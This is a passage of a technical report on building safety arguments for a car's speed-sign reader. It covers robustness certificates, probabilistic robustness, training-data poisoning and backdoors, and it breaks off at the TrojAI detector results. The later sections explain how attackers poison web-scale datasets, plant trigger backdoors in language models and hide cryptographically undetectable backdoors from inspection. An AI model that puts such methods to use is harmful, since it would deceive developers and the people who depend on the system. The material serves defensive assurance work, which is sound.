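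No component supports the assumption about a single small sticker. Software could check that the sign's outline is complete, but no monitor can measure how much an attacker has changed, because the car has never seen the unaltered sign. The assumption has to come from the threat model and stay visible in the tree. Burton notes that such assumptions need further arguments to show that they are valid and remain so in operation.

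### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and that today's guarantees may amount to "security theater". Their central point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, not whether the current label is right. If a sticker on a speed limit sign has already made the software read a 30 as a 70, the software may well certify that no small further change will alter the 70. A classifier that gave every image the same label would earn a certificate for every image, even though almost all its labels would be wrong.

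This objection is decisive against treating a large radius, calculated while the car is driving, as a sign that nobody has tampered with the image. It has much less force against certified accuracy on labelled test images. The team knows that the photographed sign is a 30, and counts it only if the reader outputs 30 with a certificate. Any later attack that starts from that image and stays within the budget must fail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the usual interpretation is correct when the true label is known. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the harder problem of certifying images that may already contain a patch.

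Cullen's group also warn that an attacker who can see certificates learns where to look for adversarial examples, and they recommend restricting access. This changes little for the sign reader, because the better claim already assumes that the attacker has the parameters and can calculate the certificates from them. Their warning about mismatched budgets is more serious. They show that a certificate for one measure of change can cover much less under another, as the radius of 1.16 shrinks to 0.003 per colour value, and that rotating or shifting an image usually falls outside the budget. They also note that most certification software is research code, which gets much less checking than cryptographic software.

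*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues the opposite, defending certificates for small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses and as a way out of the cycle of attacks and defences. The first argument, which Carlini's group also made, gives little support to a claim about stickers. The second is stronger, because a better sticker attack published next year could overturn a clean test report but not a correct proof, provided the attack stays within the proof's budget. Certification also suits weekly retraining better than a six-week attack test. Checking 2,000 signs with 36 masks takes about 1.3 million runs of the classifier, which a team can automate and repeat for every version.

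Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They agree, but expect people to hear "guaranteed" and neglect other protections. That is a risk of communication, and the author can reduce it by writing the limits into the evidence itself. With invented results like those of Saxena's team:

```
WEAK     We have certified the sign reader (60%).

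BETTER   For 1,200 of 2,000 randomly chosen test signs, no single
         square sticker on up to 2.4% of the image changes what
         version 12 reads. The proof applies to digital images.
         It does not apply to larger stickers, to several
         stickers or to changes in how the camera frames the sign.
```

The better version cannot support G3, because G3 requires 99 signs in 100 and covers larger stickers. It can support a narrower subgoal of G3, limited to single small stickers. The testers can then skip the 1,200 certified signs in their digital search for small stickers and spend that time on the other 800 signs, on larger stickers and on printed stickers.

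## Choosing between worst-case and probabilistic measures

The 800 signs without a certificate differ in how likely they are to be misread. The sign reader might misread one of them in any heavy rain, and another only when it carries a single sticker pattern that nobody would produce by accident. A worst-case measure groups these two signs together, while a probabilistic measure separates them. The difference matters to a safety engineer but much less to an attacker, who will look for the pattern.

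Take an image x with correct label y and a budget that limits the change δ:

worst-case robustness at x = 1 if h(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget, otherwise 0

probabilistic robustness at x = P[ h(x + δ) = y ], with δ drawn at random from a stated distribution

Worst-case robustness is either 0 or 1 for a single image, and its average over the test images is the accuracy against the best possible attacker. Probabilistic robustness can take any value from 0 to 1 and is defined only for a stated distribution of perturbations. The survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) groups randomized smoothing with the worst-case methods. Although smoothing samples random noise, its certificate covers every perturbation within a given radius.

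Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, define intermediate measures with a tolerance ρ. An image passes if at most a share ρ of the random changes fools the model:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of test images with P[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.01, the model must withstand 99% of the changes. Even ρ = 0 is slightly weaker than the worst case, because it allows failures with probability zero, such as one exact image among infinitely many.

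The same tolerance can guide training. Suppose developers try 1,000 random changes to a photograph and rank them by the model's loss. Adversarial training tries to reduce the largest possible loss. With ρ = 0.01, Robey's group want to ignore the ten largest losses and reduce the eleventh. The eleventh is hard to minimise directly, so their algorithm reduces the average of the ten largest, which is never smaller than the eleventh. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk.

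### Estimating small failure rates

To check one photograph, the team can draw 100,000 random changes and run the reader on each. If the reader makes no mistakes, the team can use the same calculation as for the road test to state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000. This bound applies to one photograph and one distribution of changes. If the reader also makes no mistakes when 2,000 photographs are each tested this way, and the team wants 95% confidence that all 2,000 bounds hold at once, each bound rises to about 11 in 100,000.

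A team can also sample different photographs instead of changes to one photograph. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that must miss at most 0.2% of stop signs, with 99.99% confidence. If the test set has 100,000 images of stop signs, the component may miss no more than 148.

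Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare, because a failure with a rate of 1 in a billion takes about a billion draws to appear once. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such rates by adaptive multi-level splitting. They measure how close each changed image comes to an error by subtracting the score for the right label from the highest score for a wrong one. The model errs when the difference reaches zero. The procedure then runs as follows:

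1. Draw 10,000 random changes and keep the tenth that come closest to an error.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leads back below the level already reached.
3. Keep the closest tenth again, and repeat until that level is an error.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so nine rounds correspond to 1 in a billion. Webb's team tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes and ten billion draws per property, and still missed eight of the rarest failures. Unlike an attack test, however, plain sampling gives a result that does not depend on the testers' skill.

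### Noise and an attacker against the same classifier

A hypothetical linear classifier chooses only between 30 and 70. It multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values by a weight, adds the results and answers 30 if the total is above a threshold. All the weights have the same magnitude w, but some are positive and some are negative. Random noise with standard deviation σ affects each colour value independently.

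Most of the noise cancels out in the sum, so the total has a standard deviation of only w·σ·√150,528, or about 388·w·σ. Suppose that for one photograph of a 30 sign the total lies six standard deviations above the threshold, a margin of about 2,328·w·σ. Noise pushes the total below the threshold with probability Φ(−6), about 1 in a billion.

An attacker who knows the weights can move each value by ε in whichever direction lowers the total. Nothing cancels, so the total falls by 150,528·w·ε, and the answer changes when

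ε = 2,328·σ / 150,528 ≈ 0.015·σ

The attacker therefore needs only about 1.5% of the noise amplitude. Alternatively, they could shift 2,328 values by a full σ and leave the rest unchanged. A patch of 28 × 28 pixels contains enough values for that.

A test with 100,000 random changes would miss this weakness with a probability of 99.99%. Splitting could measure the rate of 1 in a billion, but a reviewer would still be wrong to take that number as evidence that the component resists attack. The gap arises because the effect of the noise grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs, while the effect of the attack grows with d. With five inputs, as in the aircraft networks from the verification competition, the attacker would need to change each input by about 2.7σ. A random test is therefore much better evidence about the worst case for a component with few inputs than for one that reads images.

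Real image classifiers are not linear, but the results of Robey and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show a similar gap. The budget was 8/255 per colour value, and the random changes were uniform within it:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01) | Accuracy under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
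| Robey's method | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Robey's method did best against random changes and worst under attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and found that, in most cases, adversarial training did better on both measures than methods designed for random changes. Those methods kept higher clean accuracy, and their results carried over better from training images to new ones. The two studies disagree about which training best resists random changes, but both found that this resistance does not bring resistance to attack.

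Zhang's team also tested a hybrid form of adversarial training that looks for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples. It combined the advantages of both approaches but took longer to train.

### Reliability over an operational profile

Probabilistic robustness describes what happens around one image. To obtain a failure rate for the whole component, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine it with the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. Zhao, who wrote the survey, is a co-author of both this work and *PRBench*. Dong's team divide the possible inputs into regions so small that everything in a region should have the same correct label. They estimate how often inputs fall into each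 region, sample random changes there to find the failure rate, and add up:

overall failure rate = Σᵢ (share of use in region i) × (failure rate in region i)

The team counts any region that contains data with conflicting labels as a certain failure. Images have too many regions to check them all, so they use a second network to compress the photographs, estimate the profile from the compressed versions and sample only some of the neighbourhoods around the originals.

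The weights can noticeably change the failure rate. In a simple example with two input values and 62,500 regions, the unweighted average was 0.30% and the weighted average was 0.49%, because errors clustered where inputs were common.

For the sign reader, an invented profile might have three regions:

| Signs | Share of use | Limit overstated under random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, in daylight | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
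| Wet or dirty | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Faded, at dusk | 0.1% | 5 in 100 |

The weighted total is about 7 in 100,000, just within the allowance for natural variation. An attacker can wait for a faded sign at dusk, which puts all the weight on that region and raises the failure rate to 5%. If the attacker also chooses the change, one failure anywhere in the region is enough for the attack to succeed, so the calculation becomes a worst-case measure.

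This breaks two of the assumptions that Dong's team state: that the collected data represent actual use, and that all changes within a region are equally likely. Stickers can also fall outside every region that the team samples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the regions allowed each colour value to change by at most a tenth of its range, and a sticker can change it by far more.

Kläs and colleagues offer a cruder but safer way to handle inputs outside the tested conditions, which is to count all of them as failures. If q is the share of such inputs, then:

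overall failure rate ≤ (rate in testing) × (1 − q) + q

In their example, q is 0.0005, so the stop-sign component may fail on only about 0.15% of the test images instead of 0.2%. Treating every sign that has an attacker's sticker this way would exceed what G1 allows, given the earlier estimate of how many signs attackers alter, so the profile cannot replace G3.

### The argument over probabilistic measures

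Webb's team consider it almost certainly infeasible to train a perfectly robust classifier of objects in a self-driving car's path, and unlikely that anyone could verify one large enough to be useful. If every model fails a worst-case test, it can't help a manufacturer decide which model is safe enough to install. Zhao adds that safety engineering normally requires risk to be below an acceptable threshold, not zero. Trying to meet a worst-case requirement can also make a component less reliable in ordinary use. When Dong's team adversarially trained a traffic-sign detector for a wheeled robot, its mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

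Robey's group support this case with a proof about linear classifiers that separate two Gaussian clouds of points. As the number of input features grows, the accuracy lost by withstanding any fixed share of changes below 100% shrinks towards zero, but the accuracy lost by withstanding all changes does not. The proof is correct, but it also shows the weakness of the probabilistic measure. In many dimensions, random changes rarely move a point far towards the decision boundary, so a classifier can easily withstand 99% of them and still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses the remaining 1%.

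Webb's team acknowledge that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Their method can also miss failures, because it reports zero when its estimate falls below a threshold set by the tester.

Choosing a distribution is a problem even without an attacker. Most estimators in Zhao's survey add random noise within a fixed distance of the image, which is a poor model of a dirty lens or low sun. A few cover changes such as rotation. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for when the distribution is unknown. Zhao lists moving from model-level estimates to system-level claims as an open problem and calls for end-to-end case studies.

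### Choosing a measure and wording the claim

Zhao associates worst-case measures with security and probabilistic measures with safety. G3 concerns both, so this division does not determine which measure to use for the sign reader. A more useful rule is to list everything that can vary in the image and ask whether chance or an attacker controls each item.

| Who controls the change | Measure | Example |
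|---|---|---|
| Chance | Probability, with a distribution taken from real use | Rain or sensor noise |
| An attacker who tries changes at random | Probability of at least one success over all the tries | A fraudster who submits one variation after another |
| An attacker for one part, chance for the rest | Worst case over the attacker's part, probability over the rest | A sticker seen from a moving car |
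| An attacker who controls and optimises the whole input | Worst case | An edited picture uploaded to a content filter |

When an attacker tries changes at random, the chance of success depends as much on the number of tries as on the success rate per try. If each try succeeds with probability 3 in 100,000, then 1,000 tries give a 3% chance of at least one success, and 100,000 tries give a 95% chance.

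The sign reader's attacker chooses the sticker but not the light or the angle of the approaching car. With a for the sticker and t for the view, the right measure for one sign is:

lowest value over all permitted stickers a of P[ h(t(x + a)) = y ], with the view t drawn at random

The wording should name the distribution, the attacker's part, the sample size and the confidence level. With invented results:

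```
WEAK     The sign reader is 99.997% robust.

The evidence for G2 is that version 12 never overstated the speed limit in 100,000 simulated views of each of 2,000 randomly chosen test signs. Noise, angle and light varied as in last year's road recordings. With 95% confidence, the rate of overstatement under these conditions is at most 11 in 100,000 for every one of these signs. The result does not cover changes that an attacker chooses.

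FOR G3   For at most 1 sign in 100 is there a sticker within the
         stated limits that makes the car act on too high a limit
         in more than 1 approach in 20. Angle and light vary as in
         the same recordings.
```

The better claim doesn't specify how often a sticker has to work before it counts, so the figure of 1 approach in 20 sets that threshold. Random sampling can show how often a given sticker works across different views, but the author still needs attack tests or certificates to support the claim that no more effective sticker exists.

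## Arguing protection against poisoned training data

The attack tests and certificates discussed so far evaluate a finished model, and a poisoned model can pass them. The better claim assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the training data, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Version 1 of the sign reader is the simplest case, because the developers trained it once on a fixed set of 50,000 labelled images. For poisoning, the number of images the attacker controls is the equivalent of the perturbation budget, so the author has to justify that number first.

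### How much data an attacker can control

Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the owner of a web domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, priced the expired domains in ten such datasets. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of about 100,000 face photographs, or roughly 600 images.

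A second attack exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, which are published on a known schedule and copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. The researchers estimate that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, although they expect editing limits and bans to keep real attackers below that share.

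An attacker can poison a model by controlling very few of its training images. Carlini's team simulated an attacker who controlled 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, but could not change the captions. The image model they trained on the poisoned data gave a chosen photograph the attacker's chosen wrong label in 60% of attempts. The team also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

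Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the results of this joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers mixed into each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Researchers used to state the attacker's share of the training data as a percentage, which suggested that larger datasets were safer, but those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

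The pattern held when the team fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. However, the team tested only a few simple behaviours and did not check whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the safety training that developers apply later. They call earlier evidence on that question inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

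The advice to count poisoned examples instead of quoting a percentage applies to the sign reader, but the figure of 250 does not, because the sign reader is a different kind of model with a different hidden fault. Still, an attacker could realistically poison 250 examples in a small dataset. If the developers had downloaded their 50,000 images from a list as neglected as FaceScrub's, an attacker could have bought about 300 of them for $1,000.

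### Provenance and hashes

Provenance records show where each image came from, when the company obtained it and who labelled it. Cryptographic hashes can show that an image has not changed since it was hashed. If the publisher of a dataset hashes every image at the time of labelling, users can discard any download that doesn't match its hash. This defeats the expired-domain attack as long as the publisher is honest.

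Rejecting images whose hashes have changed also discards legitimate data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images with a 2023 download. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites resize and re-encode images, which changes their hashes just as tampering would. A perceptual hash tolerates small edits, but attackers can craft images that defeat it.

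A published hash is also no evidence that anyone checked it. FaceScrub comes with hashes, but only one of its six most popular download scripts verified them. The author should therefore cite the log of the developers' own checks, including how many images failed.

Even a perfect log cannot show that training data is free of poisoning, because a poisoned image can have a valid hash, just as a model file with a backdoor can. A Wikipedia snapshot containing a malicious edit can also have a valid hash. Moderators revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so Carlini's team suggest holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections before release.

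### Cleaning the data

People can catch crude poisoning by inspecting the images. If 250 of the 50,000 images were visibly wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only 10 were wrong, the chance would be about 18%. These figures don't apply to clean-label poisoning, which leaves nothing visibly wrong.

Automatic filters have a similar weakness. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues warn in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) that filters trained on examples of known attacks may fail against new or more sophisticated ones. Souly's team point to a method that teaches a language model a response to a secret prompt although neither appears in the training text, so searching the text for them would find nothing.

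A reviewer can grade a report on data cleaning the same way as a report on sticker attacks. If the filter caught 95% of poisoned images made with methods from published papers, the reviewer needs to know how many it would catch from an attacker who had studied the filter.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of randomised training that researchers developed to protect personal data. It limits how much any single example can influence the result. For any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained models:

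P[training on the first gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · P[training on the second gives a model in S] + δ

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's effect on the parameters and adding random noise during training. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee but require more noise.

The same limit applies to a poisoned example. With δ = 0 and m poisoned images, the factor grows to e^(m·ε). Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sign reader would misread a given sign in 1% of training runs on clean data. Ten poisoned images could raise that to 2.7% at most. With 47, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Differential privacy is therefore better evidence of protection against a handful of poisoned images than against 250. The probability also refers to repeated training runs, whereas every car uses the model from a single run.

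### Deep partition aggregation

A certified defence against poisoning proves that no attacker who controls up to a stated number of training examples could have changed a given answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such proofs by splitting the data among many models:

1. A hash function turns each image and its label into a number, and that number alone determines which of, say, 250 parts the image joins. Adding or removing other images cannot move it.
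2. The developers train one model on each part. They fix the order of the images and the random settings, so the same part always produces the same model.
3. All 250 models label a new sign, and the label with the most votes wins.

An inserted image lands in one part and can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If ties go to the winner, the answer is safe against

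(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

inserted images, rounded down. With 50,000 images, each model sees about 200. Let 170 models vote for the right limit, 40 for the runner-up and the rest for other limits. The proof then covers (170 − 40) / 2 = 65 inserted images, or 0.13% of the data, because 65 switched votes leave a tie at 105 each. If ties went to the runner-up, it would cover 64. Replacing an image counts as one removal and one insertion, so the same votes protect against only 32 replaced images.

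The developers would apply the guarantee in reverse. If the 50,000 images already include up to 65 insertions, the models would have given the same answer without them. That answer could still be wrong for reasons other than poisoning, so the team should count only test signs whose true limit it knows. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger could not fool models trained on clean data.

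### An attacker with 250 images

An attacker who can insert 250 images can put one in every part, and the proof fails. Even a unanimous vote of 250 to 0 protects against only 125 insertions. A proof against 250 insertions would need at least 500 models, each trained on about 100 images, and with only 500 models all of them would have to agree. With the vote shares in the example, the proof would need 962 models with about 52 images each, and models trained on so little data would probably agree less often.

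An attack may fail even where the proof gives no guarantee, because the proof pessimistically assumes that one bad image among 200 gives the attacker complete control of a model. To learn what 250 images can do, testers would have to poison a copy of the data, train on it and count the misread signs, and the result would cover only the attacks they tried.

The author can instead try to show that few of the attacker's images got through:

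```
P1  GOAL: Inserted training images have not changed what
    version 1 reads on the certified test signs.
 |
 +-- P2  GOAL: At most 65 inserted images reached training.
 |         Sn1  SOLUTION: Log of sources and hash checks
 |         Sn2  SOLUTION: Cleaning report
 |
 +-- P3  GOAL: No 65 inserted images could change these readings.
           Sn3  SOLUTION: Vote counts of the 250 models
```

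If an attacker inserted 250 images, cleaning would have to remove 185 of them (74%). It would also have to assess each image independently. If a filter compared images with the rest of the dataset, the attacker's images could cause it to remove clean ones, and each clean image removed would count toward the limit of 65. P3 is a proof, so most of the doubt about P1 comes from P2.

### Results so far

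The vote of 170 to 40 is optimistic for most images. Levine and Feizi measured these results, where the last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that half of the test images provably withstand:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Proven for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
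| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models raises the maximum possible guarantee but leaves each model with less training data, and on both datasets the second effect outweighed the first. Even the better traffic-sign result is not accurate enough for a car, because the models' combined vote was wrong on about one in ten ordinary signs.

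Results are much better against an attacker who can change labels but not images, such as a dishonest labelling contractor. All the models can then share visual features learned from the whole set without its labels. On the traffic signs, 400 models trained this way reached 95.8% accuracy, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 176 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines partition aggregation by reusing each part of the data in several models, which gives stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n examples to do a task well and has N, the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n, whatever the defence. If this is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible,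 and large improvements have to come from more data or from learners that need less of it.

Newer work also assumes a limit on how much the attacker can alter each image. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a random sample of the data with random noise added. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the method kept a certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned, while an earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5%. This result assumes that each altered image moves a distance of at most 1, whereas a small sticker on a road sign measured 43.3 on the same scale. On the full set of digits, the method had almost no advantage over sampling alone at a distance of 2. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

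### Certificates for a single training run

Sosnin and colleagues follow one training run instead of training many models. For every parameter, they calculate a range that is certain to contain its value, whatever the attacker did within the budget. Each training step updates the parameters using the average gradient over a batch of images. An arbitrary image could have an enormous gradient, so the method clips every gradient value to between −κ and κ before averaging. In a batch of 500 images with κ = 1, five replaced images can shift each value of the average by at most 5 × 2 / 500 = 0.02.

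After one training step, each parameter has a small range instead of a single value. This makes the gradients of the clean images uncertain too, so the ranges widen with every step. If the model outputs the label 30 for every combination of parameters in the final ranges, that prediction is certified.

This calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but its ranges can become too wide to prove anything because it assumes the attacker can pick a different five images for each parameter, which no real attacker can do. Sosnin's team found that useful guarantees often required large batches or short training. They also found that guarantees were weaker with several classes than with two, which matters for a sign reader because it has to choose among several limits.

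Exact calculation removes this slack by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) does this for standard training, without clipping or other changes. However, Sosnin's group point out that such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large ones quickly. Neither approach is yet a practical source of evidence for an image model trained at full scale.

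### Poisoning aimed at a few signs

An attack meant only to make the reader worse overall can be detected by testing. If accuracy on a trusted set of test signs falls from 97% to 90%, the team will notice before release. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) distinguishes this kind of attack from targeted poisoning, which aims at one known input, and from subpopulation poisoning, which aims at a defined group, such as 30 signs at dusk. If that group makes up 1 in 1,000 signs, a test on 2,000 signs includes about two of them, and misreading both would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

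*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that some learners cannot avoid subpopulation poisoning. The theorem applies when the data consists of k groups and the algorithm decides the label of each group as a whole. For any dataset of n examples, some attack that adds at most n/k examples changes the resulting model more often than not. With 50,000 images and 500 groups, that is at most 100 images. Intuitively, if the training data contains 100 dusk images labelled 30 and 100 similar ones labelled 70, the algorithm cannot determine which the attacker added.

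Partition aggregation has trouble with the same small groups. If the data contain 100 images of 30 signs at dusk, each of the 250 models is trained on 0.4 of them on average, so most models have to generalize from other signs and the vote is likely to be close. An average hides this, so the author should report certified accuracy for each group.

The paper acknowledges that a real learner may not decide group by group, and that the proof covers only defences without human input. People could collect and check a separate test set for every group, but they would need to guess which groups an attacker might choose. The checking is also expensive, because showing that the reader misreads at most 1 sign in 100 in each of 500 groups takes about 300 error-free results per group, or 150,000 labelled images in total, three times as many as the developers used for training. Vulnerability varies widely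 between groups, so a team with less money could run trial poisoning attacks first and use its test images on the groups that fail most easily. If the attacker targets one particular sign outside one particular school, a test set will almost certainly not contain it, and the argument has to rest on where the training data came from.

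## Whether the absence of a backdoor can be argued

Clean training data does not protect the sign reader from a contractor who tampers with the training code or the finished parameters, or from a supplier whose network already contains a backdoor. The statement "the sign reader has no backdoor" could mean any of four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What would refute it | Where the evidence comes from |
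|---|---|---|
| Nobody inserted a backdoor. | Proof that someone tampered with the data, code, random numbers or parameters | Control over the training process |
| The model contains no backdoor. | A trigger that works on the model | Inspection of the finished model |
| Nobody can trigger a backdoor on the road. | A printed trigger that works on a passing car | Certificates and limits on the attacker's access |
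| A triggered backdoor injures nobody. | A triggered misreading that makes the car speed | The map check and the rest of the car |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Training can leave a weakness that works like a trigger although nobody planted it. A backdoor that responds only to exact pixel values may exist but be useless to an attacker who can only print the trigger. G1 requires only that the car act on a safe limit, so the author does not have to prove all four claims. Each one that holds still reduces how often the map has to correct the reader.

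### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Inspection can fail even when the inspector has every parameter of the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. Here "black-box" and "white-box" refer to the inspector's access to the model, not the attacker's.

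Their black-box construction works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key:

1. The attacker adds a small network that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of every input as a message and the rest as its signature.
2. If the signature is valid, the added network overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual.
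3. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the rest.

The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody without the key can then find an input on which the original and tampered models differ, so no amount of testing would expose the backdoor. Someone who can inspect the model's internals might still notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser's team prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with the same outputs, so that ordinary gradient training no longer changes the network.

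The white-box construction covers much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer of cosine units:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ so that, for one secret vector k, every product gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine, and so of the sum and the answer. Telling these vectors from honest ones would require solving lattice problems, and much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on those problems being hard. A similar construction for a single layer of ReLU units relies on a different hardness assumption. In both cases the trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random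 numbers.

This white-box result does not apply directly to the sign reader, because training adjusts every layer of that deep network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation makes a program's code impossible to understand without changing what the program does, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof assumes one-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation, and the paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. The result still gives the car maker a good reason to refuse an obfuscated model.

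These backdoors rely on precise numerical changes to the input, which an attacker who can only put stickers on signs would struggle to deliver through a camera in changing light. Goldwasser's team note, however, that error-correcting codes could make the signature version less fragile. The theorems therefore rule out the claim that inspection has shown that the model has no backdoor, but they weaken the claim that nobody can trigger one on the road much less.

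Backdoor detection also has a limit that does not depend on cryptography. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who replaces some of the training data. The detector has to decide whether this happened without knowing what the attacker's examples look like. They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than random guessing. This holds even if the detector can examine the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data.

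If the number of possible examples is finite, a universal backdoor detector needs a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. The sign reader's input has 150,528 colour values with 256 levels each, so under the theorem's conditions the required number of training images would have more than 180,000 digits. Pichler's team stress that detectors for particular kinds of backdoor can still work, so a scan report should list the kinds its detector can find.

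Some backdoors also look like ordinary learned features. An attacker can mislabel training photographs that contain a natural object, such as a red car, so that the object becomes the trigger. If the sign reader reads every sign on a yellow pole as 70, an inspector may be unable to tell whether someone planted this trigger or the training images happened to include many 70 signs on yellow poles. The origin hardly matters for a safety argument, because an attacker can paint a pole in either case. The claim about the model should therefore also cover accidental triggers.

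### What TrojAI measured

The largest public test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. From 2020, research teams wrote detection software, and NIST ran it on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The software ran on machines isolated from the internet, so researchers could not examine the test models or adjust their methods along the way.

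The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the team has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to a possible trigger. For the sign reader, the software would search for the smallest patch that makes the model read most other signs as 70, then do the same for each other limit. If 70 needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model is suspect. The method needs a lot of computation and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

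TrojAI scored detectors mainly by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 17 test rounds, the AUC for trigger inversion ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. A reviewer needs a different figure, the share of backdoored models that a detector catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, then at 5% false alarms:

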